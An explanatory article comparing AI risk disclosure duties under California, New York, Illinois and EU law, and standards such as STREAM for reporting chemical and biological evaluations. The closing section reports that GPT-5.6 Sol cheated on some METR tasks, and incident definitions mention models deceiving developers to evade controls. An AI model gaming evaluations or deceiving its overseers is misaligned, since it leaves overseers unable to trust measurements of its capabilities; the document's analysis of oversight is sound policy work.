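# Making AI risk disclosure consistent across safety frameworks, audits and public reports

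## What AI developers disclose about risk, and to whom

In AI risk disclosure, companies that build advanced AI models report the severe harms their models could cause and what the companies do to prevent them. These harms include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks and models that escape their developers' control. The duty to report falls mostly on developers of frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models and which laws usually define by the amount of computation used in training. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all build such models.

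At first, AI developers disclosed risk voluntarily. In 2025, California's legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". California, New York, Illinois and the European Union now have disclosure laws. Each law has its own authority, deadlines and names for the documents, so a company describes the same risk several times, for readers who often see different versions.

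### Where the duties come from

Twenty leading AI companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to write and publish a safety framework and to assess and mitigate their models' risks, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, in which the Washington think tank CSIS compares nine sets of frontier AI rules and proposals.

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers "systemic risk", a wider category than the American laws use. According to a guide to these laws by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, developers have had to comply since 2 August 2025, and the EU's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began have until August 2027. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its chapter on safety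 and security. Meta declined to sign and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act.

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified type. Its strictest requirements apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential filings under the law.

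New York's RAISE Act is structured much like California's law. The governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state has already opened its registration portal, and the Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A new office within the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme.

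Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) highlights that, unlike the two earlier state laws, SB 315 requires developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework and audit duties do not apply until 1 January 2028.

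Congress has passed no equivalent. The leading federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that would override only state laws less strict than the bill. Federal testers see some models before release, but by agreement with the companies.

### The five kinds of document

| Document | Who writes it | Who receives it | Is it public? | When it is due |
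|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer | The public (US states); the AI Office (EU) | Yes in the states, with redactions; in the EU a summary, where necessary | Standing document, with a review at least yearly |
| Model report | The developer | The public (US states); the AI Office (EU) | As for the framework | Before or at a model's release |
| Risk report | The developer | State authorities, which receive summaries on internal use | The state filings are confidential | Every three months, unless another schedule applies |
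| Audit report | An independent auditor | The developer, then the Illinois authorities and the public | A summary and a redacted copy | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Incident notice | The developer | State authorities; the AI Office | No, though the states publish anonymised totals | Within hours or days, by type of incident |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it approaches ten subjects, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). These include the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the mitigations that follow, the use of outside assessors, the protection of model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model) and the risks of using models inside the company. A developer that breaches its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1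 million. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. In the EU, a signatory to the Code of Practice must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

The model report applies the method to one model. Developers often call it a system card or model card, and California accepts either if it contains the required information. Every frontier developer there must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and languages. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. In the EU, signatories must go further and justify to the AI Office why the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

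The state laws require a model report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to third parties. A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no model report, however capable it is. A risk report can cover that gap because it assesses, with evidence, how large the risks are from all of a developer's models, including internal ones. SB 53 requires a large developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but not a full risk report. It exempts those summaries from public records requests.

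The audit report is the only one of these documents that the developer does not write. In Illinois the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviation and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. METR calls this a procedural audit because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework and published its reports, not whether its models are safe. Outside evaluators do different work, testing models for dangerous capabilities, but news coverage tends to call both "third-party" review.

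An incident notice is short. A developer gives the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies and a plain description. The state laws' term is critical safety incident, and it covers four things:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to model weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
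- a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk

Confidential filings can reach readers beyond the initial recipient. California's authorities may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. New York's office may also pass on the internal-use summaries. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University will help New York's office review published frameworks.

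### Duplication, divergence and conflict

Duplication occurs when two authorities require the same information. From January 2027, a large developer that assesses the catastrophic risk of its internal models will have to send separate summaries of the assessment to California and New York, under clauses with mostly the same wording.

Disclosure requirements diverge when authorities demand similar information in different terms. California and New York require safety frameworks to cover the same ten subjects. But a California framework must describe how the developer "approaches" them, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the amended RAISE text, requires a framework that "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" them. A framework that satisfies California's law could therefore be too brief for New York's.

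Two legal duties conflict when nobody could meet both. New York's 72-hour deadline for incident notices does not conflict with California's 15 days, since a developer that files everywhere within 72 hours meets both. Online child safety laws provide a real example of conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, pointed to laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the collection or retention of the personal data that verification needs.

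Frontier AI disclosure seems to produce few conflicts of this kind, because a fuller or earlier report usually satisfies the less demanding authority as well. The state laws let a developer redact a published document where federal or state law requires it. That clause does not mention foreign law, so a developer facing a conflicting EU rule would need another ground for redaction, such as trade secrets or public safety. The duties in New York and Illinois apply in addition to those under other laws, so a developer subject to the same requirement under two statutes must meet both unless a specific provision excuses it.

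### Five things "harmonising" can mean

Schruers told the same panel that the real question is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach or not". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center also saw a case for federal consistency, but wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. They could both get a "harmonised" system and still disagree about whether it was good, partly because the word covers at least five arrangements.

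The three states define catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost identically, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory template. Their disclosure requirements still differ, because Illinois requires an audit report that California does not.

Authorities can ask for the same content. California's transparency report and the EU's Model Report both cover the developer's risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played. A company could write one account of its bioweapon tests and use much of it in both, although the two documents rest on different definitions of risk. (The EU's includes harmful manipulation, for instance, and California's does not.)

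The EU's Model Documentation Form is a shared template with set headings for a model's licensing, technical specifications, training data, energy use and other details. Two companies can complete every heading of such a form and still have measured different things. The American states require closely matching content but have no common form. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the engrossed version that preceded the governor's signature, requires machine-readable summaries of risk assessments but prescribes no particular format for them.

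A table can also map one rule to another. The European Commission's guidelines, quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), suggest a version of this to companies that have not signed the Code, which may carry out a "gap analysis" comparing their own measures with the Code's. Such a table shows the gaps but does not close them or relieve the company of any duty. The guidelines also warn that non-signatories may face more requests for information, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply.

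Finally, an authority can accept one filing in place of another. This is the only one of the five arrangements that by itself reduces the number of duties a company has to meet. Under California's interoperability provision for incident reports, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal rule that is "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's. A developer that declares its intent to follow that rule then counts as compliant with the state's, even if the federal rule uses different definitions or a different form. New York has a similar provision but still requires a copy of each federal report when the developer files it, so a company could write one report but would have to send it to both authorities. A separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a substantially similar safety protocol satisfy the state's requirement by agreeing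 to be bound by the EU's safety and security rules.

*New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports over an existing platform for financial regulators. California might then read what a developer told New York, but sharing that report would not mean California accepts it in place of its own, so the developer would still have to file one there.

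### One finding in five documents

Suppose a developer tests a new model before release and finds that it gives people without laboratory training substantial help with a step in making a biological weapon.

The safety framework will contain the threshold against which the developer judges this finding, but not the finding itself. If the company set its threshold at "substantial help to a novice", the model has crossed it. The states' definition of catastrophic risk instead refers to "expert-level assistance in the creation or release" of a weapon. It also requires a foreseeable and material risk of mass casualties or enormous damage, and excludes information that anyone could find in similar form from a source other than an AI model. The developer could therefore say truthfully that the model crossed the company's own threshold but poses no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. A reader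 who saw those two statements in separate documents would reasonably think one was wrong.

In the model report, the developer must summarise the test and its result. It may redact details to protect public safety, an obvious step for a biological finding, but it must describe the redaction and the reason for it as far as safety allows. The public might then read mostly about the model as released, with filters that block dangerous requests, while the AI Office reads about the model with and without those filters. Both accounts can be accurate and still give their readers quite different ideas of what the model can do.

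For the summary on internal use, the developer has to consider who has access to the model and whether anyone could steal the weights, because some employees may work with a version that has few safeguards. The developer might call the risk low because few people have access, and in the same month tell the AI Office that the model would be dangerous without filters. The statements can differ further because a quarterly summary may describe an earlier version of the model that scored differently. These discrepancies matter legally because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company will find it easier to claim the exception if it can show which version and which safeguards each statement referred to.

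An Illinois auditor would check whether the developer ran the assessment its framework calls for, applied the mitigations it promised and published the required summary. If so, the auditor can report substantial compliance, and the published summary of the audit may not mention biology. A reader could easily mistake a finding of compliance for a verdict that the model is safe. But the auditor is well placed to notice a mismatch, because Illinois gives auditors access to the unredacted versions of whatever the developer published under the Act.

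The test result does not trigger an incident notice, because nobody has been harmed and the model has deceived no one. If a user later gets the same help from the released model and the police intervene before anyone is hurt, that case does not seem to fit any of the four kinds of critical safety incident either, though the EU Code can require the developer to review its framework after a near miss. If the attack succeeds and kills enough people to meet the threshold in the state laws, the developer must explain within days why the event counts as an incident. The AI Office will already have the Model Report in which the developer argued that the risk was acceptable.

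## Comparing the legal requirements item by item

A developer that must describe one finding in several documents needs to know what each law requires before writing any of them. A practical way to find out is to build a table with a row for each requirement and a column for each law. Each cell should quote the law's operative words and give the type of developer that owes the duty, the date the duty begins and the version of the text quoted. The version matters because New York replaced its whole statute in March 2026.

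A row is marked as duplication if a document that satisfies one law would also satisfy the next unchanged, as divergence if the document would have to be fuller or earlier, and as conflict if no version of it would satisfy the next law. Thresholds require no document, but a developer can apply the same test to its calculations. If three laws use the same revenue figure, the developer needs only one calculation.

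The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's signed Act supply most of the wording for those two states. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* sets out New York's amended terms. Kodama and Chen summarise the EU's Code of Practice.

| Requirement | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois | EU | Mark and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
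| Training computation | More than 10^26 operations | Same, if the model has a link to the state | Same as California | 10^25 FLOP | Duplication among the states; divergence from the EU, whose threshold is ten times lower |
| Revenue | Above $500 million for "large" developers | Same | Same | No revenue test | Duplication among the states; divergence from the EU |
| Risks covered | Help with weapons, autonomous cyberattack or serious crime, and evading control, above a casualty or damage threshold | Same | Same | Help with weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control | Duplication among the states; divergence from the EU, which covers more |
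| Framework contents | How the developer "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | California's wording, from 2028 | Framework for the AI Office; the Code also sets security and testing standards | Divergence: one detailed document can serve everywhere |
| Model report contents | Basic facts; large developers add risk summaries | Same | Same, with machine-readable summaries | Adds a justification for accepting the risk | Divergence in format and depth |
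| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Almost the same | Almost the same | Kodama and Chen list none | Duplication among the states |
| Audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 | Outside evaluators test new models, with exceptions | Divergence: Illinois audits the company, the EU tests the model |
| Publication | Framework and model report, with redactions | Same | Same, plus the audit findings | Full text to the AI Office; a public summary where necessary | Divergence: one text in several redacted versions |
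| Maximum penalties | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Divergence in amount |

No row amounts to a conflict.

### Thresholds and risk definitions

The state laws count the computation in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A developer therefore has to keep a running total, and further training can take a released model over the threshold. SB 53 also applies as soon as a developer starts a training run it intends to take past 10^26 operations.

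The EU has two compute thresholds, as CSIS explains. At 10^23 FLOP, developers must produce technical documentation and a copyright policy. At 10^25 FLOP, they must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. The AI Office can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk and can waive the duties for a larger one.

Outsiders find the computation row hard to fill in. CSIS cites Epoch AI, a research group that estimates how much computation developers use to train models. As of May 2026, Epoch had identified three models above 10^26 FLOP and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that the states' rules for large developers would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI. Kodama and Chen, however, also name Google and Anthropic among the developers subject to California's law. Epoch's count is probably too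 low because developers often keep their training details secret.

The revenue figure includes affiliates and covers the previous calendar year. A small laboratory can therefore count as a large developer if its parent company has high revenue, and a start-up that passes the revenue threshold during one year becomes a large developer on 1 January of the next.

The states' shared definition of catastrophic risk covers only deaths or damage from a single incident, so a model that helped thieves steal $2 million from each of a thousand companies might never meet the $1 billion threshold. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight, so a $2 billion attack seems to fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model at every step.

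Kodama and Chen's list of the Code's four systemic risks includes "cyber offense" without this condition. A test of how much a model helps human hackers can therefore be central to an EU filing but barely relevant to a Californian one. A developer can still run one set of tests for both filings if it records whether a person or the model directed each attack.

The requirements in these rows could diverge over time. Each year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of frontier model and frontier developer, but the legislature would have to make any change. New York's law gives its regulator direct rulemaking authority, according to Gluck.

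### Framework wording, testing and fines

Gluck thinks that New York's use of "handles" where California uses "approaches" may make no practical difference, or may at most suggest that New York expects more explanation of how the procedures work. But her chart leaves out the words "in detail", which appear in the New York Legislature's *Transparency requirements* (2026). Kodama and Chen read New York's law as requiring a more detailed framework, and the statute's wording supports that reading. Illinois uses California's wording, so a framework detailed enough for New York should satisfy all three states.

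Illinois's framework duty begins in 2028, but its subsection on model reports has no start date, so on its wording the reporting duty begins when the Act takes effect in January 2027. From then until 2028, large developers must summarise assessments carried out under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. A company with a California framework could rely on that one. The summaries must also be machine-readable, which neither California nor New York requires.

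The laws in the audit row require different activities. Under the EU Code, outside evaluators test each new model unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. CSIS notes another exception for companies that cannot find suitable experts. The Code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business days with the model before release. A company that hires outside evaluators for the EU can report their involvement in its California and New York documents but will still need the Illinois audit.

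The states require summaries on internal use, but the EU's rules have a gap here. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A laboratory could therefore run such a model internally for months and owe summaries to state authorities before the EU's duties applied.

New York and Illinois also make large developers register, disclose their main owners and pay a share of the scheme's running costs. Developers renew every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026) gives New York's penalty for a missing or false registration as $1,000 a day, and the Illinois General Assembly bill has the same figure. California has no registration scheme.

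The fines for breaching the main duties are much larger. The engrossed Illinois bill sets the same two-step maximum as New York and lists failure to have an audit among the violations. Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine a developer up to a percentage of its turnover, so the EU maximum, unlike the state maximums, grows with the size of the company.

### Looking for a true conflict

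Most of the apparent conflicts disappear under the marking test. The states require a developer to publish a document that the EU may accept in confidence, but the developer can still publish a document it has filed with the AI Office. Retention periods also differ, but a developer can keep everything for the longest period that applies. The states require developers to keep unredacted versions of published documents for five years, Illinois requires them to keep an audit report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, and CSIS gives the AI Act's general period as ten years.

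Export controls come closer to a real conflict. CSIS reports that a federal directive issued on 12 June 2026 blocked non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the AI Office to request access to some models to evaluate them, and the office's European staff could not evaluate a model that no foreigner may use. But a model closed to all foreigners is hardly on the European market, so most of the EU's duties would no longer apply to it.

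A narrower order would be harder to reconcile with EU law. The US government could let Europeans use a model with its safeguards on but bar foreigners from the version without them. The Code lists access to a minimally safeguarded version as something evaluators may need, though only where it is compatible with the model's security. The developer could hire American evaluators for the outside tests. But if the AI Office's own staff requested access, the developer might have to either refuse the request or violate the US order.

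Federal contracts could cause a similar problem within the United States. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a developer. The engrossed Illinois bill has no matching clause. It lets developers redact *published* documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, but it does not mention redacting the confidential summaries on internal use. If a federal contract forbade a developer to send such a summary to a state, the developer could not obey both the contract and the Illinois Act. A court might then have to decide whether federal law overrides the state duty.

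Both cases are hypothetical, and both arise from national security restrictions on sharing information rather than from the disclosure laws themselves.

### CSIS's comparison of nine frameworks

CSIS compared nine frameworks, not only the laws in force, to find out what a federal law could borrow. Six are state bills, three of which have become law in California, New York and Illinois. The other three bills are Michigan's H.B. 4668, Massachusetts's S. 2630 and California's S.B. 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The remaining frameworks are the safety and security chapter of the EU Code, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators.

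Four measures appear in all nine:

- a safety framework that the developer updates
- publication of that framework, often with redactions
- an assessment of the model's risks
- steps to reduce those risks

CSIS also found security measures in every framework except Anthropic's. The differences lie in what the frameworks cover:

- *Who owes the duties.* S.B. 1047 would have bound computing providers and auditors as well as developers. California's and New York's current laws bind only developers.
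- *Which models count.* The EU's computation threshold is lower than those in most American bills. Michigan's bill uses spending instead, and would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computation for a model and over $100 million across their models in a year.
- *Which kinds of risk count.* The EU adds societal risks, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.
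- *How severe the harm must be.* The American bills set high thresholds for deaths and damage, while the EU's wider approach includes disruption to infrastructure and environmental harm.

According to CSIS, the texts agree on how to govern a model but differ on what to govern. It attributes the agreement to "coevolution", in which the same companies, researchers and campaign groups helped shape several of the texts. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported S.B. 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU Code. Several of the state texts are also partly based on one another. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be.

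The four shared measures are also too general for a developer to judge whether one document is enough. For example, a risk assessment that omits manipulation could meet California's requirements but not the EU's. CSIS's list is useful for choosing the rows of a comparison table, but filling in each row requires checking the detailed wording.

The study helps explain why the audit row is so uneven. In July 2025, California's legislators amended SB 53 to require the use of third-party evaluators, but they removed the requirement before the final vote. New York dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition, while Illinois kept its audit.

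### Three developers

A developer whose largest model took 3×10^25 FLOP to train is not covered by any of the three state laws, whatever its revenue, because the model is below 10^26 FLOP. If the developer offers the model in the EU, it must meet all the duties for models with systemic risk, unless the AI Office waives them. If it has signed the Code, it would send the AI Office a framework and a Model Report. Otherwise it would have to show by other means that it complies with the Act. The developer also has to track later training, because more than 7×10^25 additional FLOP of reinforcement learning would take the model past 10^26 and make it a frontier model in all three states.

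A second developer has trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP and had revenue of $300 million last year, including its affiliates. It is a frontier developer under the state laws, but not a large one. In California it must:

- publish a basic model report
- report critical safety incidents
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- protect employees who report dangers

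The company does not have to publish a safety framework or risk summaries, or send summaries on internal use to the state. New York's and Illinois's laws will impose similar basic duties from January 2027, though New York's has no whistleblower provisions. The company does not have to register in either state or hire an Illinois auditor.

The civil penalties in SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill apply only to large developers. This company therefore has duties in both states but doesn't face those fines, although its employees could still sue in California over retaliation. The EU has no revenue test, so the company has the same duties there as a much richer competitor. It could keep its American filings to a few pages but would have to justify the model's risks in full in its EU filing.

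The third developer also used 2×10^26 FLOP but had revenue of $5 billion. California already requires it to produce a framework, a model report with risk summaries, internal-use summaries and incident reports. In January 2027 it must register in New York and Illinois and start meeting New York's versions of the California requirements. Illinois does not set a later start date for its own internal-use summaries, so the company could file twelve summaries a year on the default schedule, four in each state. Its first Illinois framework and audit are due in 2028.

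In the EU, the richest of the three companies has to produce no more kinds of document than the other two, but it could be fined far more. Its maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, would be about $150 million, compared with New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation.

### How comparisons go wrong

New York's law has produced the most outdated charts because the state's governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature later passes a second one with agreed changes. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) describes how this happened with RAISE. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with that of California's law. She and the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that took much of its text from California's law but kept several of New York's provisions.

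The New York Legislature's March 2026 amendment to the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the original Article 44-B and replaced it with a new article of the same number. A chart from the winter of 2025–26 could therefore quote the signed law correctly and still be wrong about what developers must do in 2027.

According to CSIS, the earlier version applied to models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost at least $100 million in computation. The current law covers a developer that spent $80 million on a run of 2×10^26 FLOP, which the earlier cost threshold would have excluded. The current law also omits the earlier version's ban on releasing high-risk models.

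Old copies of the law stayed online after the amendment. In spring 2026, CounselStack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use* still displayed the repealed section 1421, which required a "large developer" to write a "safety and security protocol". The current terms are "large frontier developer" and "frontier AI framework". Section numbers can also identify an old copy, because section 1422 covered violations in the old article but covers reporting in the new one, where violations are in section 1427. Public.Law's *Responsible Ai Safety and Education (raise) Act* listed the old sections in its index even though the same website had a page for the new section 1428. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's commentary *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* also uses the old term "large developers".

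Careful comparisons also contain mistakes. Gluck writes that every frontier developer must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including assessments of internal use. SB 53 requires only large developers to publish summaries, and the summaries on internal use go to a state office in confidence. CSIS makes the opposite mistake by describing SB 53 as covering only developers with revenue of at least $500 million. The developer with $300 million in revenue would publish more than the law requires if it relied on Gluck, and might publish nothing if it relied on CSIS.

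CSIS also gives Illinois a 15-day deadline for incident reports, but the Act sets 72 hours. It gives SB 53's start date as January 2027, which is a year too late. It defines "FLOPs" as operations per second, a measure of a computer's speed, whereas the laws count the total operations used in training. It also suggests that auditors in Illinois could face penalties, but the engrossed bill penalises only large developers.

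The EU AI Act binds every developer above the threshold that offers its model in the EU, but the Code's detailed measures, such as outside evaluation of each new model, bind only its signatories. Charts of EU law often use a single column for both, which can wrongly suggest that the Code's measures bind a non-signatory such as Meta. Separate columns for the Act and the Code, with a note of which companies have signed, avoid this error.

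## Reporting standards for evaluations and risk management

The disclosure laws require large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but leave them to decide how much to say about each test. Two companies could both report a score of 60% on a biology test even though only one gave its model internet access. A reporting standard lists the details a developer should state so that outsiders can interpret the score.

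### STREAM, for chemical and biological tests

Researchers from METR, Stanford University, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) wrote *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025), a detailed standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. It has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. A model report earns half a point on a criterion for giving the minimum information and a full point if it also gives all or most of the remaining information.

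In the table, "elicitation" means the prompts, tools and other methods testers use to get a model's best performance. A "baseline" is a comparison score, usually from human experts.

| Criterion | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.i Threat | Capability tested, type of attacker and route to harm | Why the test suits that threat, and its limits |
| 1.ii Meaning of scores | Whether a score could be strong evidence for or against the capability | Score ranges, reasons, and whether the developer set them before testing |
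| 1.iii Example | One question and answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is representative |
| 2.i Size | Number of questions used | Size of the full test and how the developer chose a subset |
| 2.ii Format | Type of answer required | Scoring details and departures from the designer's method |
| 2.iii Answer key | Who wrote it and how | Quality checks |
| 2.iv-a Human graders | Qualifications and affiliations | Number and recruitment |
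| 2.iv-b Human grading | Instructions, and whether graders knew whose answers they marked | Graders per question and how they settled disagreements |
| 2.iv-c Human agreement | Whether agreement was high | A statistic |
| 2.v-a Automated grader | Underlying model | Modifications to it |
| 2.v-b Automated grading | Instructions and marking scheme | Example prompt, number of gradings and how they were combined |
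| 2.v-c Grader check | Whether people or another grader checked it | Level of agreement, or why there was no check |
| 3.i Version | Versions tested and whether they match the released model | Estimated difference in capability if they do not |
| 3.ii Safeguards | Safeguards active and any attempts to bypass them | How thorough the attempts were, or why there were none |
| 3.iii Elicitation | Prompts, sampling and tools | Detailed settings and resource limits |
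| 4.i Score | Mean, maximum or other suitable figure | Clear labels and reasons for the choice |
| 4.ii Uncertainty | Confidence interval or similar | Number of runs |
| 4.iii Other conditions | Results under different conditions, or a statement that there are none | Summary figures, or why there are none |
| 5.i-a Human participants | Number and qualifications | Recruitment and possible bias |
| 5.i-b Human scores | Summary figures | Uncertainty and differences from the model's test |
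| 5.i-c Human conditions | Time allowed and resources | Incentives and time spent |
| 5.ii-a No human baseline | Why not | Supporting details |
| 5.ii-b Other comparison | Another way to interpret the score | Why it is valid, and its uncertainties |
| 6.i Conclusion | Risk level and its effect on decisions | Weight given to each test and to other evidence |
| 6.ii Contrary evidence | Results that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the developer registered them in advance |
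| 6.iii Forecast | Likely improvement in the near future | Reasons, and when a model might reach the next threshold |
| 6.iv Time | How long staff had to consider the results before release | A rough figure |
| 6.v Disagreement | Whether notable doubts or disputes arose | What they were and how the company handled them |

No test has to meet all 28 criteria. Normally, either the human or the automated grading criteria apply, and either the criteria for tests with a human baseline or those for tests without one. The grading criteria don't apply to multiple-choice tests, so a multiple-choice test with a human baseline has to meet 20.

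The model report itself has to contain all the required information. If a benchmark's designers published human scores but the developer leaves them out, the report fails the criteria on human scores. Citing the company's safety framework earns no credit either, although the developer can copy the framework's threat descriptions into the report. The developer can withhold sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes a statement from that party in the report.

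STREAM grades only how well a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if the report gave readers enough detail to see the flaws. The criteria also don't fully cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, or uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with the model's help. STREAM requires the developer to name its safeguards, but GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work.

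STREAM also does not require a full list of the tests a developer ran, so a company could leave out unfavourable ones. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a newer proposal, includes questions about whether the developer tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, and which audiences received the results at each stage. The second question is especially useful when regulators and the public receive different documents. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has a separate standard for reports on internal use, and SecureBio follows a standard called AEF-1 when it tests models for developers.

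No developer appears to have publicly adopted STREAM, but some recent reports contain details it calls for. SecureBio disclosed that it tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, with a biological content filter switched off. In cybersecurity, which STREAM does not cover, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) names the software through which the model worked and states that the developer, Reflection, had not tuned it for cyber tasks. Readers can infer that a better-equipped attacker might achieve more with the model than the tests showed.

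### How three model reports scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so the scores show what developers already disclosed, not whether they complied.

For most tests, two authors scored the report separately, and all three then settled disagreements together. Only one author initially scored the Gemini report. The authors also sent their judgments to the companies for comment. All three had helped write STREAM, so they knew the criteria well but also had an interest in showing that the standard was useful.

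The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for long-form questions about biological risk. The best-documented test in the Claude report met 11 of 23, and the best-documented one in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues also recorded the best practice for each criterion in any of the reports. On that measure, developers had fully met eight of 23 criteria and partly met another eight. (The total is probably 23 rather than 28 because a test normally uses one grading method and one kind of baseline.) None of the reports met the other seven. No report gave example questions, a full account of elicitation or concrete results that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

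Some omissions changed how a reader would interpret the scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI reported 59% for both o3 and its predecessor o1, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended method, in which a model must find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the report, so OpenAI could hardly have explained the difference, but the case shows how much the answer format matters.

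The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took the harder version of the virology test. Anthropic's report described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but gave no example, so readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

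Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models, or too little to score, so the industry average was probably worse. Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has become more detailed over time, so the scores may be a poor guide to reports from late 2026.

### Why test conditions matter: GPT-5.6 Sol

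In June 2026, METR estimated the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The model cheated on some of the tasks, and the estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, gives the three results:

- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure
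- 71 hours if METR discards the affected data
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement of the model's capabilities.

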